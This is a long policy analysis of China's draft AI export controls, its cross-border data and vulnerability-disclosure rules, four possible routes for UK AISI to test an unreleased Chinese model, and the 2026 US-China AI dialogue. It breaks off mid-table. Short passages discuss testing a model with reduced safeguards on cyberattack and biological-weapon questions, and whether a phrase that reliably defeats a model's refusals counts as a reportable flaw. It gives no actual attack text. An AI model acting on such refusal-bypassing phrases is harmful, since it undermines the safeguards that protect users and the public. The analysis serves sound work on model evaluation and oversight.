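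The important-data entry has two exceptions. One applies if the developer could lawfully have obtained the data from public sources. The other requires the developer to meet all of these conditions:

- important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data;
- it has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned;
- the developer has taken the necessary security measures; and
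- the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

If a developer trained on 40 trillion tokens and officials measured the share in tokens, the 0.1% limit would be 40 billion tokens, or roughly 400,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The condition on improving core technology could matter more, because a small set of specialist data, such as unpublished results from a weapons or chip laboratory, might fail it at a far lower share.

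JT&N stresses that these entries apply to the model whether or not the data goes with it. A company could keep every training document in China and still need a licence to send the weights abroad. The next section covers the separate rules on exporting the data itself. JT&N describes no exceptions for core data.

### Exclusions and easier routes

MOFCOM's main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. On that basis, it says that foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or a software subscription is not an export of the model's technology. Neither is "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, which the ministry has not precisely defined. These answers describe how the final catalogue would work, and JT&N advises companies not to treat them as exemptions already in force. Ordinary API service also does not seem to fit any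 of the three specific cases for registration, because the customer receives outputs but no right to the weights.

Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers is also outside the controls. This exempts the published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not anything their developers kept private. Companies that publish weights usually don't release their training code and data. ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model, so its weights would not qualify for this exemption.

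For some other exports a company would still need a licence but would get it automatically. MOFCOM promises approval practically upon filing for:

- open-source release of AI technology;
- computing centres abroad that a Chinese company builds and runs itself;
- manufacture of chips abroad;
- joint research that uses overseas resources; and
- participation in setting international standards.

The ministry also says that a company that puts a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad could use the automatic route, because the risks there are relatively easy to control. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, would get further help with technology exports for building capacity, sharing technology and writing rules.

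The difference between an exclusion and an automatic licence matters most for open-weight models. The controls no longer apply once the weights are public. But the weights are not in the public domain before release, so releasing them would be an export that needs a licence, even if MOFCOM granted it at once. The ministry would already have a procedure for slowing such releases if it later decided to.

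### One model of 2 trillion parameters

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has finished a closed model with exactly 2 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10^25 operations in training. The model has no ranking because it has not been released. A company in Singapore asks for the weights so it can run the model on its own servers.

The developer first checks the model against the draft. The model is far below the computing limit, and there is no information on which to apply the ranking test, but it meets the size test, which starts at 2 trillion. The weights therefore count as core technology. The developer then checks the training data. If the model was trained on core data, the final rules would forbid the export, and the deal could not go ahead under the draft as written. If it was trained on important data and neither exception applied, the model would also be restricted under a second entry.

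Until the final catalogue takes effect, the developer must register the deal with MOFCOM before sending the weights, even if the two companies signed the contract in September and the developer has already delivered some of the files. It must also check the existing catalogue and, if it is sending any training data, the rules on exporting data.

Once the catalogue takes effect, registration would give way to a licence. Under China's existing regulations on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to decide on an application. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, and only then may the developer negotiate in substance and sign a contract. It then submits the contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The two stages could take nine weeks, not counting the time the companies spend negotiating or preparing the documents. The developer's choice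 of route would make a large difference:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Now | Under the final catalogue, if it follows the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Customers abroad use it through an API, app or website | Apparently no registration | No licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Registration if the move involves a licence to a foreign unit | Automatic licence |
| A foreign company receives the weights | Registration | Ordinary licence |
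| The developer publishes the weights | Probably registration | Automatic licence |
| A foreign buyer takes control of the developer | Registration | Ordinary licence |

The Singapore company could avoid the licence by using the model over an API, if it accepted the usual limits of hosted access.

### From the July meetings to the final catalogue

The draft followed months of talks with the companies. In early July, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had spent the previous month meeting leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, took part. The talks covered closed models, some open-weight models and unreleased models, according to World Journal's account of the report, *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型* (2026). Officials also raised the idea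 of treating leaks or theft of core AI technology as a national security offence, perhaps a criminal one.

Later that month, the Financial Times reported that regulators were discussing limits on sending key training data abroad and on foreign downloads of model weights, according to Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026). Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) confirms that the report described MOFCOM as leading the talks and listed Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) among the companies involved.

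The October draft is milder than much of this. It does not limit foreigners' ordinary use of Chinese models, and it gives open-source releases an automatic licence. MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies before publishing, and the exclusions protect what those companies sell abroad. But the draft does cover unreleased models. Unpublished weights cannot qualify as public technology, so a large model would be under tighter control before an open release than after it. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies a reason to release their largest open models before the rules become final.

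Public comments closed on 15 November. JT&N's article, dated 17 November, still treats the catalogue as a draft, but it relies on documents published by 17 October, so it doesn't show whether a final version has been published since then. MOFCOM published the draft of the previous revision on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the final version took effect on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect in late April 2027. The ministries could move faster or change the thresholds first, and they have promised to keep adjusting the list as technology advances.

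### Why Beijing wants the controls

MOFCOM gives safety as its main reason for the controls. A spokesperson said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that the malicious-code technology on the list could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government networks, and would be dangerous in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". The restrictions are also meant to keep AI under human control. The ministry calls the revision routine, says that other major economies have similar controls, and denies targeting any country.

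Outside observers mostly see the draft as part of a contest over technology. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries where China has a growing lead. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, welcomes it as a counterweight to American chip controls and a shift from worrying about foreign chokeholds to guarding assets that others want. A headline on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 presents the draft as retaliation for those controls.

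South Wind Window offers a more specific explanation, arguing that a failed takeover did much to push China towards formal AI export controls. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators began investigating within two weeks, blocked the sale in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it would become independent again. The duty to register when a foreign party takes control of Chinese technology fits this account closely. Under the final rules, officials could stop such a sale through export licensing, whereas in the Manus case they had to rely on a foreign investment review.

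The draft's design suggests that it is motivated partly by safety and partly by competition. The bans on malicious-code tools match the ministry's stated worry about attacks, but the rules on large models match it much less well. Someone abroad could still misuse a powerful Chinese model through an API, which the draft excludes, or by downloading weights whose release MOFCOM had licensed automatically. The draft does slow the transfer of private weights, code and training methods to foreign companies, which is how a competitor would catch up. Chinese leaders may not see much difference between the two aims. Xi Jinping said in a 2020 speech that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, and ChinaTalk cites the speech as a reason not to treat safety and competition as rival explanations.

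## Chinese rules on sending data abroad, and four ways a foreign test could be run

Export controls cover a model's technology, but a foreign test also moves data, such as the tester's questions, the model's answers and any documents the developer shares. China regulates data under separate laws, which a company could break even if MOFCOM had approved the test. Most of what a tester needs is fairly easy to send under these laws. Samples of training data and newly discovered software flaws are harder to send, and one article bars companies from giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval.

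### What crosses the border

| Material | Which way it moves | Likely status under Chinese data law |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Into China, if the model runs there | Ordinary data in most cases |
| Outputs | Out of China | Ordinary data, or personal data if the model repeats real people's details from its training |
| Logs | Stay with the developer, which may send the tester a copy | The same as the prompts and outputs they record |
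| Training-data samples | Out of China | Often personal data, possibly important data |
| Technical documents | Out of China | Ordinary data, though some may count as controlled technology |
| Findings | Both ways | Ordinary data, with separate rules for undisclosed software flaws |

The Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", according to a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). Model weights fit that definition. But the CAC has said its rules on sending data abroad apply only to important data and personal information, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. Global Times reported that all other data may cross the border freely.

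Important data is harder to recognise than personal data because it is defined by how much harm a leak could do. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, narrows this only to data about a specific field, group or region, or data of a certain precision and scale. According to the law firm JunHe, a national coordinating body oversees the catalogues of important data, while sector regulators and local governments write the specific lists. The national laws and regulations do not name model outputs or test results as important data, but a sector regulator could still add them, for example if it decided that a model's success rate against Chinese power-grid software was too sensitive to share.

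In JETRO's translation, the State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, have been designated secret through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a set time. A commercial chatbot is therefore not a state secret just because it is powerful. But a developer that had worked for the military might have state secrets in its training data, and officials could classify a particular test result. MOFCOM already asks for a secrecy grade on its registration form for technology exports, so a developer that had to register would need to consider secrecy anyway.

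### The transfer rules, step by step

A developer that wants to send a foreign tester a sample of its training data would first check it for state secrets, which have their own law, and for core data, which the 2024 regulation leaves to other state rules. A company that breaks the core-data rules in a way that endangers national security can be fined 2 million to 10 million yuan, and prosecuted if the breach is a crime. A sensible company would not send either kind of data to a foreign government without explicit permission.

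If the sample contains important data, it must pass a security assessment organised by the CAC. The developer must also assess the risks itself, including the recipient's integrity and whether the contract would bind the recipient in practice, which would be awkward when the recipient is a foreign government. The developer can skip the CAC's assessment if no regulator has told it, or announced publicly, that this data is important. But it must still check for important data and declare any it finds.

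Personal information is subject to the Personal Information Protection Law. The 2024 regulation lists the main routes abroad: a CAC security assessment, certification by a specialised agency, or a standard contract with the recipient on terms set by the CAC. Which one a company needs depends on how many people's information it has sent abroad since 1 January of that year, under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024):

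| Information sent abroad since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | CAC security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
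| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | CAC security assessment |

Sensitive information includes health records, biometric data, religious belief, financial accounts and people's movements. Under a stricter rule, operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, generally need the CAC's assessment to send any personal information abroad. A large cloud company that also develops models might be such an operator.

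Suppose the sample mentions 6,000 people and contains nothing sensitive about them. A developer that had sent no other personal information abroad that year would need none of the three procedures. If its overseas business had already sent details of 95,000 other people, the total would reach 101,000 and the developer would need a standard contract or certification. If the sample also included the medical records of 40 people, the developer would need one of those two however small the total, because the sensitive category has no lower limit.

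A company that sends data on fewer people still has duties to them. Under the 2024 provisions, a company sending personal information abroad must, as the law requires, inform the people concerned, obtain their individual consent and assess the impact on them. It must keep the assessment for at least three years, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Companies that choose certification must complete all three steps before they apply, according to Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025). A developer that collected millions of web pages has no practical way to contact everyone named in them, so it would do better to remove personal details or to describe the training data without sending any.

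A company that passes the CAC's assessment can rely on the result for three years, but only for the purpose, method, scope and scale that the CAC assessed. One approval might therefore cover a series of similar tests, but the company would probably need a new one if a tester later asked for a different kind of data.

The Data Security Law punishes illegal exports of important data with a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) in serious cases. These fines are small for a leading developer, so regulators' power to suspend its business or revoke its licence is a much stronger deterrent.

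More broadly, China can subject activities that may affect national security to a security review whose decision is final. Chinese police and state security agencies may also obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and companies must cooperate. These agencies could therefore obtain the developer's logs of a foreign tester's questions, so the tester could not safely send questions based on secret material.

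### Whether a testing institute is a law-enforcement body

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. It covers any amount of data, however harmless. A company that breaches it can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence if the consequences are serious.

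The law does not define a law-enforcement institution. UK AISI and CAISI are not courts, police forces or prosecutors, and their testing rests on voluntary agreements, so on an ordinary reading Article 36 does not cover them. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls and in 2020 put the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 on its trade blacklist. Staff from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and some of those agencies might investigate crimes. A Chinese official could reasonably ask where the results would end up. The EU's AI Office would be harder to place outside Article 36 than either institute, because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models.

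Recent practice suggests that Chinese officials take a broad view of foreign regulators. On 19 August 2026 China's Justice Ministry found that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in its investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). The EU was enforcing its rules on foreign subsidies, which is regulatory, not criminal, enforcement. The ministry used a separate regulation, so the case does not settle what Article 36 means. MOFCOM has a third set of rules, against the unjustified application of foreign laws in China. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists these rules alongside Article 36.

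A voluntary test is much less likely to trigger any of these rules than one that a foreign law requires. The developer could reduce the risk further with a contract that bars the institute from passing raw data to enforcement agencies. It could also ask for approval, but Article 36 names neither the authority that would give it nor a deadline. The same article lets Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so an agreement between governments could remove the doubt.

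### Software flaws found during a test

A cyber evaluation can turn up a flaw that nobody has reported before. The industry ministry, the police ministry and the CAC jointly issued China's rules on such discoveries, which took effect on 1 September 2021. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has published the full text in a machine translation, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

The rules apply to companies that provide hardware or software, network operators, and anyone who discovers, collects or publishes flaws, as Han Kun also explains. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules only encourage others to report flaws. In *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, the security expert Schneier (2021) describes the reporting duty more broadly, as applying to anyone in China who finds a flaw.

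Article 9 matters most for foreign testers because it bars people from giving undisclosed flaws to overseas organisations or individuals other than the company that provides the product. Schneier reads this as a general ban, with an exception that lets researchers warn foreign manufacturers. However, the article's opening refers to people who publish flaws through websites, the media, conferences or competitions. A confidential test report is not published, so the ban might not apply to it. A careful developer would assume that it does, because a ban on "providing" flaws to foreigners would add little if it covered only publication.

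Suppose UK AISI is testing a Chinese model remotely from London, and the model finds a new flaw in an American web browser. Under the broad reading, the developer is allowed to tell the browser's maker but not UK AISI. However, UK AISI already has the information from the model's answer. The 2021 rules don't address whether the developer illegally provided it by running the model or the tester discovered it independently, outside China.

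The rules cover software, but they do not settle whether a flaw in the model itself, such as a phrase that reliably defeats its refusals, is a security vulnerability. If it is, a developer that learned of such a phrase from UK AISI would have to send the details to the ministry within two days. The 2024 regulation adds a 24-hour deadline when a flaw in a company's product harms national security or the public interest. *An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, discusses the two duties together.

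Western governments would worry about where these reports go. The ministry must share them with China's national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, and the police ministry, and through CNCERT/CC they can reach organisations with offensive missions, according to a second Atlantic Council study. A tester that told a Chinese developer about an unfixed flaw in Western software would risk the information reaching those organisations, even though the rules do not clearly oblige the developer to report other companies' flaws.

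There is little evidence of how strictly China enforces the ban on telling foreigners about software flaws. The Atlantic Council's earlier study counted the flaws that researchers reported to several large software makers and found that the rules had no clear effect in most cases. Reports from Chinese companies to Microsoft did fall, from 1,090 before July 2020 to 230 afterwards, but the study attributes this mostly to the American blacklisting of Qihoo 360, which had supplied 691 of the earlier reports. All of these reports went to manufacturers, which the rules allow, so they don't show how China would treat a report to a foreign government.

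Testers could avoid most of these problems by using only software with planted flaws, or old versions whose flaws are already public. But such tests give less evidence of whether a model can find new flaws in current software, which is one of the abilities governments most want to measure.

### One request, four routes

Suppose UK AISI approaches the Hangzhou developer from the export example, which has finished a closed model with 2 trillion parameters and plans to launch it in six weeks. UK AISI wants to ask a version of the model with reduced safeguards 30,000 questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also wants the technical documentation and a sample of 10,000 training documents. The developer used no core or important data in training.

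The training sample is subject to the same personal-data rules whenever it leaves China, so the developer would probably remove personal details or leave the sample out. The developer would also need to check the documentation, because a detailed account of the architecture or training methods could count as core technology under the export rules. A summary of the developer's own safety tests should be fine.

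### Hosted access from abroad

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on servers in Hangzhou and UK AISI connects to it from London. The developer does not have to complete filing, because the service is not open to the mainland public. The CAC's transfer rules are also unlikely to apply, since answers about malware or pathogens would rarely contain personal data. If UK AISI's questions included information about people in Britain, the developer could send that information back without any of the three procedures, as long as it added no Chinese personal information or important data. A model that recited a real Chinese person's phone number might break that condition.

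It is unclear whether MOFCOM would treat the connection as an excluded service. UK AISI would receive answers but no weights, like the ordinary API customers the planned exclusion covers, and JT&N does not say the exclusion is limited to models already on sale.

JT&N warns, however, that a company must still look at what it actually delivers, because controlled documents, model files or technical permissions supplied with a service could fall under the rules. A tester that only reads the model's answers is fairly safe, but one that also receives the model's internal calculations, or a tool for retraining it remotely, gets more than an ordinary customer does.

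The other doubt is whether the exclusion would cover a model without its safeguards. The exclusion applies only to models in the restricted class, and the draft would prohibit exports of some hacking tools altogether. The prohibited entries have conditions tied to sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure and defence systems, so a general model with weakened refusals would probably stay in the restricted class. But the developer would be removing the feature that stops the model from writing attack code, and MOFCOM has not said how it would classify the result.

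On the most natural reading, the developer needs no formal approval for hosted access unless officials decide that Article 36 applies. It would still be wise to ask MOFCOM in writing, because the interim rules let the ministry require registration in unlisted cases.

UK AISI could learn a lot this way about what the model can do. It could not use secret questions, because the developer would see them. It also could not confirm that it was testing the model the developer would launch, although it could later repeat some questions on the public version and look for large differences. It would not see the training data.

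### Weights sent to a government computer

If the developer sends the weights to Britain, UK AISI can run the model on its own machines. The file would be about 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

The export rules treat this transfer like the sale to the Singapore company. The developer must register it now, and would need an ordinary licence under the final catalogue. The licence could take nine weeks and the launch is six weeks away, so the developer would have to apply well before finishing the model or delay the launch. A joint safety test might qualify for the automatic approval that MOFCOM has promised for some joint research, but the ministry has not said so.

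Data law adds some uncertainty. Weights are data stored in China, so if UK AISI counted as a law-enforcement body, the developer would also need approval under Article 36. Models can memorise personal details, but it is unclear whether this means a file of weights "contains" personal information. If it did, the developer could hardly count the people concerned, so the thresholds would be impossible to apply.

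This route gives the tester the most access, since holding the weights would also let UK AISI examine the model's internal workings and see what further training could add. UK AISI would still learn nothing about the training data or the public service's filters unless the developer provided them separately. The developer would also face the greatest risk of theft.

### Foreign staff at the developer's site

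UK AISI could instead send a team to Hangzhou to use the model on the developer's computers. The staff would need visas, and Chinese officials would surely have to approve a visit by a foreign government team. The weights would stay in China, which would avoid the most obvious form of technology export.

Even if the test took place on the developer's premises, testers who studied the source code could carry that knowledge home, and officials might count that as an export. MOFCOM has also regulated the sharing of technology inside China. Its October 2025 notice of controls on rare-earth technology included a separate form for controlled technology provided within the country (MOFCOM, 2025). Rare earths fall under a different control system, so this is a precedent at most, but a developer could not assume that everything done on site was exempt.

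Holding the test in China would not by itself avoid Article 36 either. Whether the article applies depends on who receives the data and where it is stored, and its text does not mention crossing a border. If UK AISI were a law-enforcement body, showing its staff the files in Hangzhou could be a breach.

The vulnerability rules would be stricter than in a remote test, because UK AISI's staff would be discovering flaws on Chinese territory and the rules would bind them directly. On the broad reading of Article 9, a tester who found a new flaw in American software could tell its manufacturer but not their own head office. The staff would also be subject to Chinese criminal law, including the law on state secrets. For a cyber test, this may be the least attractive of the four routes.

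A clear advantage of testing on site is that the team could question the engineers, examine training documents without the developer exporting a copy, and perhaps retrain the model on the spot. Notes containing personal details would still be subject to the transfer rules when the team left. UK AISI would also have to trust computers it did not control and leave its secret questions in Britain.

### The developer's own servers in a third country

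The developer could put a copy of the model on its own servers in Singapore and let UK AISI connect to them. Singapore belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so both sides might accept it as the location. As with any restricted model a company puts on its own overseas cloud, the developer might have to register the move now and would get an automatic licence under the final catalogue.

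It is unclear whether MOFCOM would still see the risk as manageable if the servers' only purpose was to let a foreign government test a model without its usual safeguards. Rented servers might not qualify as the company's own cloud.

This route largely avoids the problem with Article 36, because the article covers data stored in mainland China and the test logs would be in Singapore. But the Data Security Law also provides for liability when data handling abroad harms China's national security or public interest, and Chinese agencies could press the parent company for the logs. Singapore's laws would also apply. The CAC is more cautious about public products that depend on foreign infrastructure, according to Yin and colleagues, so the developer should keep the test servers separate from the service it plans to file in China.

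If the developer ran the servers alone, UK AISI would learn about as much as it would through a connection to Hangzhou. A trusted institution in Singapore that supervised the machines could keep the questions and answers from the developer, which might allow more sensitive tests, and could record a digital fingerprint of the weights. If the developer later published the weights, anyone could compare the fingerprints to see whether the testers had examined the same version. For a closed model, the institution would also need to inspect the launched copy, which would require the developer's separate agreement.

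## What Beijing says about foreign testing and has agreed to discuss

None of the rules covered so far clearly forbids a Chinese developer from letting a foreign tester use an unreleased model remotely. Whether a developer would dare depends on what officials want, and the best public evidence of that is their statements and their agreements with Washington. The two governments began an AI dialogue in September 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expects it to cover methods of testing models before release. But neither government has reported any agreement that would give one country's testers access to the other's models.

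### Statements about foreign testing itself

In reports on the autumn's talks, no Chinese official takes a position on whether a foreign government could test a Chinese model before release. The idea that Beijing would treat foreign testing as a security risk is therefore an inference from what officials say about foreign AI and international rules. Officials may have addressed the question elsewhere, so the lack of a stated position in these reports is not evidence of a refusal.

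The closest thing to a stated condition comes from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media. Shortly before the September summit in Washington, it argued that the two countries could hold substantive discussions only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked equally well on its own companies, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The post is not government policy, and Chinese officials were discussing AI with Bessent within days, without waiting for Washington to meet the condition.

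Still, Beijing could easily use the argument against a request for testing. Testing in the United States is voluntary, so an American official who demanded a binding right to test Chinese models would be asking for more than Washington requires of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Foreign AI as a threat

Chinese security officials warn about American AI models much as American officials warn about Chinese ones. On 13 September Chen Yixin, head of China's spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, published an article on the dangers AI poses to the country. He singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI, warning that people could use them to "weaponize" software flaws and threaten critical infrastructure. He also worried that people "with ulterior motives" could use AI to undermine China's political and ideological security.

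The cyber risk that worries Chen is close to what American and British testers try to measure, but his article is about American models. The most natural remedies for the risk he describes are stronger Chinese defences or Chinese access to American models, and neither requires China to open its own models to foreigners.

His article does give some idea of how the ministry might view a foreign test. If UK AISI ran a cyber evaluation on a reduced-safeguard version of a Chinese model, it would learn how well the model can attack computers and might learn about flaws in software that Chinese companies use. The ministry already fears that foreigners will turn such flaws into weapons, so it would probably want a say over both kinds of information. MOFCOM's safety argument for its export controls, that hacking tools could reach hostile users, suggests a similar concern.

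Keeping foreign testers away from unreleased models would not stop foreigners from finding vulnerabilities in Chinese products that are already public. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the AP that an American security firm's recent discovery of AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, China's main messaging app, was also causing concern in China. A security official could conclude that China should find out what its own models can do before foreigners do, and that foreign testers have useful experience.

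Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese officials have less reason to help American testers if they believe the testers mainly want evidence for that view.

### Replies to American criticism

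When Americans criticise China over AI, Chinese replies in the press tend to focus on American motives. In a mid-September essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. He argued that this would require cooperation with China, but that Washington should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". When the US government accused China of extracting capabilities from American models, China accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

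The response to a measure against one developer was milder. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, citing supply chain, data security and other risks. A Global Times (2026) article on 5 November pointed out that Microsoft already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its own customers, and presented the order as the government narrowing buyers' choices. The article did not dispute the security findings.

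The article does not connect the order to CAISI's evaluations. But a Chinese developer deciding whether to admit American testers would notice that the US government both tests Chinese models and bans them from its computers. It would want to know in advance how that government could use an unfavourable result. A promise from CAISI would not be enough, because other departments make procurement decisions.

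### Closed groupings and the United Nations

Beijing's general position is that AI governance should be open to all countries, with a role for the United Nations. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about a new declaration on AI supply chain security, signed by the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. Mao said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster.

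Her answer was not about testing, but Beijing could easily extend it to testing. Five of the nine partners (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom), together with the United States, make up six of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes. The network compares test methods and has nothing to do with chip supplies, but a Chinese diplomat could fairly describe a request from it as coming mostly from countries that had just joined an American security framework.

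China supports international AI rules in forums where it has more influence. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. In September Xi Jinping urged the BRICS group of large emerging economies to speed up work on a global governance framework and set up an open-source AI community.

In late November China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, also issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting multilateral governance of military AI and the UN's role in it, according to the Arabic-language site El Balad, which cited the South China Morning Post. The statement concerns military uses, so it does not cover a commercial chatbot before launch, but it suggests that Beijing would accept a tester with a UN mandate more readily than CAISI. Such a body would probably need the agreement of both Washington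 and Beijing, however, and in Shenzhen in November Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Chinese officials also insist on equal treatment. At a dinner in New York in November, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to build a relationship of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", in the Chinese wording reported by Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). At the same dinner, Bessent also called for "balance and reciprocity". Both were speaking about relations as a whole, but either phrase would be awkward to reconcile with testing only one country's models.

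### Chinese arguments for technical cooperation

Several people with ties to the Chinese government, and some writers in Chinese media, want more technical contact. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that the two governments should "go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. He said the question was how to manage the balance.

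China Daily, a state-run newspaper, welcomed Bessent's November proposals in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). Its editors wanted the two countries to put cooperation first, limit competition and work together to prevent misuse. But they said Washington was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China, and told it not to politicise technology. A Chinese negotiator would probably say something similar, agreeing to talks but complaining about chip restrictions.

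The proposal closest to pre-release testing is Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November. Abiri proposed that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared duties of this kind would be more ambitious than an exchange of methods because they would bind companies, but they would not require foreign testers, since each government could enforce them on its own developers.

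Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an AI agent initiative at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, told Global Times that Chinese and American firms could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards for agents. Companies are already doing some of this. In October the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation took on OpenAI's Open Responses, which handles communication between applications and models, and Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which provides isolated environments for running agents. Testers also need isolated environments, so a Chinese and an American institute could in principle build their tests on the same public tools without showing each other a model.

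### From the May summit to Shenzhen

After Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI development and governance. Little had happened on this by mid-September. Around that time David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, argued on television that China had already rejected slowing development of the most advanced AI, and that the United States could not check whether China kept any promise.

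The first talks took place the weekend before the Washington summit, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired them, and Bessent focused on setting up a channel for serious incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. On 24 September, a MOFCOM spokesperson confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and promised to stay in close contact on follow-up work, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

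At the summit, Xi and Trump then endorsed a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Days later, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokesperson had confirmed Beijing's interest in continuing.

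By late October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent set out his expectations on 10 November, in the speech in which he mentioned an exchange on testing. He also said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

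The channel was still not working in mid-November. Sources told Reuters that senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly, according to VOA. Part of the problem may be that nobody has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, listed candidates in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*: a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line.

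Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported that Xi urged Trump to cooperate on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary does not mention specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech portal Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

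Trump went further the same day, telling reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us." In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

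| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
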